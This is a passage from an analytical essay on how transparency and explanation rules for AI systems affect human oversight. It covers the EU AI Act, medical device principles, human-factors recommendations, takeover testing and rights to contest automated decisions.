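At each level, the assessor checks whether the feature is present. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so a user manual can be enough. Winfield and colleagues think this minimum is adequate only for some limited and harmless uses. They want developers to choose the level for every audience by assessing the risks, and to report it. In one of their fictional examples, the maker of a hospital cleaning robot decides against levels 3 and 4 for users because the robot has only a few behaviours. The company gives that reason in writing, so anyone who disagrees can see what it left out and why.

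The Lion Air crew's manual did not mention MCAS, but a manual that described how the aircraft behaves with a faulty sensor would have had to mention it.

The higher levels for users are harder to justify from the evidence. The draft defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of a system's behaviour, which should rule out unfaithful explanations. But an assessor can easily confirm that a robot answers "why did you do that?" without checking whether the answer is true. Winfield and colleagues also cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model. So a product could move from level 2 to level 3 and mislead its users more.

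Accident investigators who use logs face much less of this difficulty, because they have months to compare a log with other evidence and don't have to decide in a few seconds whether to follow the system.

### Principles for medical devices

In June 2024 the American, Canadian and British medical device regulators jointly published transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. The principles create no legal duties of their own. They advise manufacturers to work out who needs information about a device, what they need to know, and when and how to provide it. This information includes the device's intended use, performance, known limitations and, where available, its logic. The principles also advise manufacturers to involve users throughout the design.

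The 2024 document builds on more general principles that the same three regulators published in 2021. One was that developers should focus on how well the human and the AI perform as a team, not only on how well the model performs. This comes close to recommending a joint test, but it does not specify a test or a passing score.

### What human-factors specialists recommend

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, an international professional association, sent the US government eleven recommendations in 2025 in its *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership*. The document goes further than the AI Act in several places. The same recommendations also appear in the society's policy statement, *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*.

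The Society wants safety-critical systems to explain each recommendation or action in a form suited to the user. While running, they should also show their mode, their assessment of the situation, the reliability of their data or sensors, their confidence, and whether they can handle what comes next. Developers should expose and eliminate biases that affect people unequally, and tell users about known limits on where a system works. The Society says users can't be expected to make up for biases that even the developers may not know about.

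For the same reason, it recommends making developers liable for how their systems perform. It argues that it is wrong to hold users responsible for a machine whose limits they had little chance of understanding. It also recommends testing safety-critical systems with representative users and requiring that they detect failures and take over safely in the time available, even when they are inattentive or busy with something else.

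### Does required information improve decisions?

The evidence most clearly supports telling users what a system does and where it is weak. A lack of this information contributed to the Lion Air crash, and users who know only a system's average accuracy can't tell which cases to decide themselves. The evidence therefore supports the requirement in Article 13 of the EU AI Act to describe the circumstances that affect a system's accuracy.

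However, the instructions go to the deployer, and the loan officer who makes the decisions may never read them. The deployer has to turn them into guidance that reaches the officer at the right time, such as an on-screen warning or a rule about which applications a person must decide alone.

The evidence supports the Society's recommendation on real-time information better than its recommendation on explanations. Displays of an agent's reasoning and uncertainty greatly improved discernment in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, although later results were less favourable. But the Society asks for at least five types of information at once, and in some experiments an extra item cancelled the benefit of the others. A law that required the whole list could produce worse displays than one that let developers test which items help.

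The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society cites three studies as evidence that explanations help. One, by Bass and colleagues, appears to be the air traffic study in which graphics of uncertainty helped, so it is evidence about displays rather than explanations. Most experiments in which people judged an AI's output with and without explanations gave mixed results, and heat maps did little to protect clinicians from deliberately biased models. A legal duty to explain a system's outputs to the people who supervise it is therefore hard to defend on the ground that explanations make those people more accurate.

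The duty in Article 14 to enable awareness of automation bias has weak support too. People can know about a bias and still be subject to it. A course in AI literacy did not protect physicians from planted errors, though it may have barely covered automation bias. The AI Act also contains a general duty on AI literacy, which the European Parliament and Council relaxed in July 2026. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI literate, and now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. Neither version requires evidence that staff make better decisions.

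Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how difficult the awareness duty is to enforce. An inspector can check that a warning exists, but not whether a radiologist still has it in mind at the hundredth scan of the day. They also argue that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, people miss more failures when they have other tasks while monitoring a system, and the deployer decides how many tasks staff have. However, Article 14 lets a provider specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and these could include limits on workload.

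Telling users about bias had only modest effects in Goyal and colleagues' lending experiment. The group performance figures covered by Article 13 may be more useful to an organisation comparing products before buying one, because it can reject a biased system altogether.

A less noticed amendment to the AI Act in July 2026 may do more to expose bias. Auditors need to know which group people belong to, but European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, when strictly necessary and under safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems. This removes a legal obstacle, but a bank that never recorded its customers' ethnic origin will still have no such data to analyse.

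### Testing the person and the system together

The Society's proposed takeover test measures the result that the other duties are supposed to produce. Uber's test car in Tempe could hardly have passed it with any manual or explanation, because its alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Such a test needs many participants. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that at least 95% of users will take over safely. If n people take part and none of them fails, the developer needs an n for which

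0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives 59 people. To show that 99% of users will manage, the developer needs 299 people without a single failure. Repeating the test with the same few people isn't a good substitute, because a failure surprises a person most the first time.

Test sessions also differ from ordinary work because participants know someone is watching them, and an afternoon in a simulator can't reproduce the inattention that sets in after months with a reliable machine. The Society asks developers to account for low vigilance and distraction, which would make a test more realistic but longer. Software updates add to the work of testing, since a change in the system's behaviour can invalidate an old result.

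For systems that give advice, the test should measure discernment, and the system's mistakes should be about as rare in the test as in real use. This makes the test slow, because with an error rate of 5%, a participant has to judge 400 cases to see 20 wrong outputs.

The passing score also needs thought. The Society wants a safety-critical system to be at least as safe as manual operation, both when the automation is reliable and when it is not. Suppose doctors working alone are right 80% of the time (the figures are invented). Using an AI that is right in 95% of cases raises their accuracy to 90% in those cases but lowers it to 40% in the rest. Their overall accuracy rises to 87.5%, so the AI prevents more than a third of their errors. Read strictly, the Society's condition would still exclude it. The strict reading makes more sense for a car or an aircraft, where one failed takeover can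 kill many people, than for a tool whose errors somebody can correct the next day.

Liability could encourage such tests without a regulator having to design them, because a developer who pays for accidents has a reason to find out how users behave. The experiments on trust and reliance do not test this argument about incentives. But a hospital can also cause over-reliance on a well-designed product, for example by doubling its radiologists' workload, and it has less reason to stop if only the developer pays.

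### Explanations that let people contest a decision

The people affected by a decision use an explanation differently. A refused applicant needs to know what to object to and doesn't have to judge whether the system is generally reliable. She may also have facts that neither the system nor the bank employee has, such as an income higher than the figure on file. Similarly, a defendant who can see the entries behind a COMPAS score can correct the typing errors that worry Rudin.

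The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people the right to obtain from a deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies if the deployer bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't cover critical infrastructure, and it applies only where no other EU law already provides it. The legislators' commentary, reprinted by Springlex (2024), adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without such explanations.

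An older right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main law on personal data. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn personal data into the result. A complicated formula would not be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

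The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which can be true and still leave out what matters most. If the bank in the invented loan example mentioned only the size of the loan and not the university, the applicant would have no reason to contest the part of the decision that might be discriminatory.

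Article 86 seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, because it lies outside the chapter that the legislators postponed. How much effect it has yet is unclear, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027. A bank that buys its software also depends on the provider for much of what it would have to explain, and the provider's duty to supply that information also starts in December 2027.

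The case for these rights requires explanations to be faithful, whether or not they make supervisors more accurate. A person who receives a plausible but false reason will gather evidence against the wrong point. The person affected also has to make the complaint, and people with little time or money may not use the right. Even a successful complaint reveals only one mistake, because a refused applicant can't see how the bank treated other applicants.
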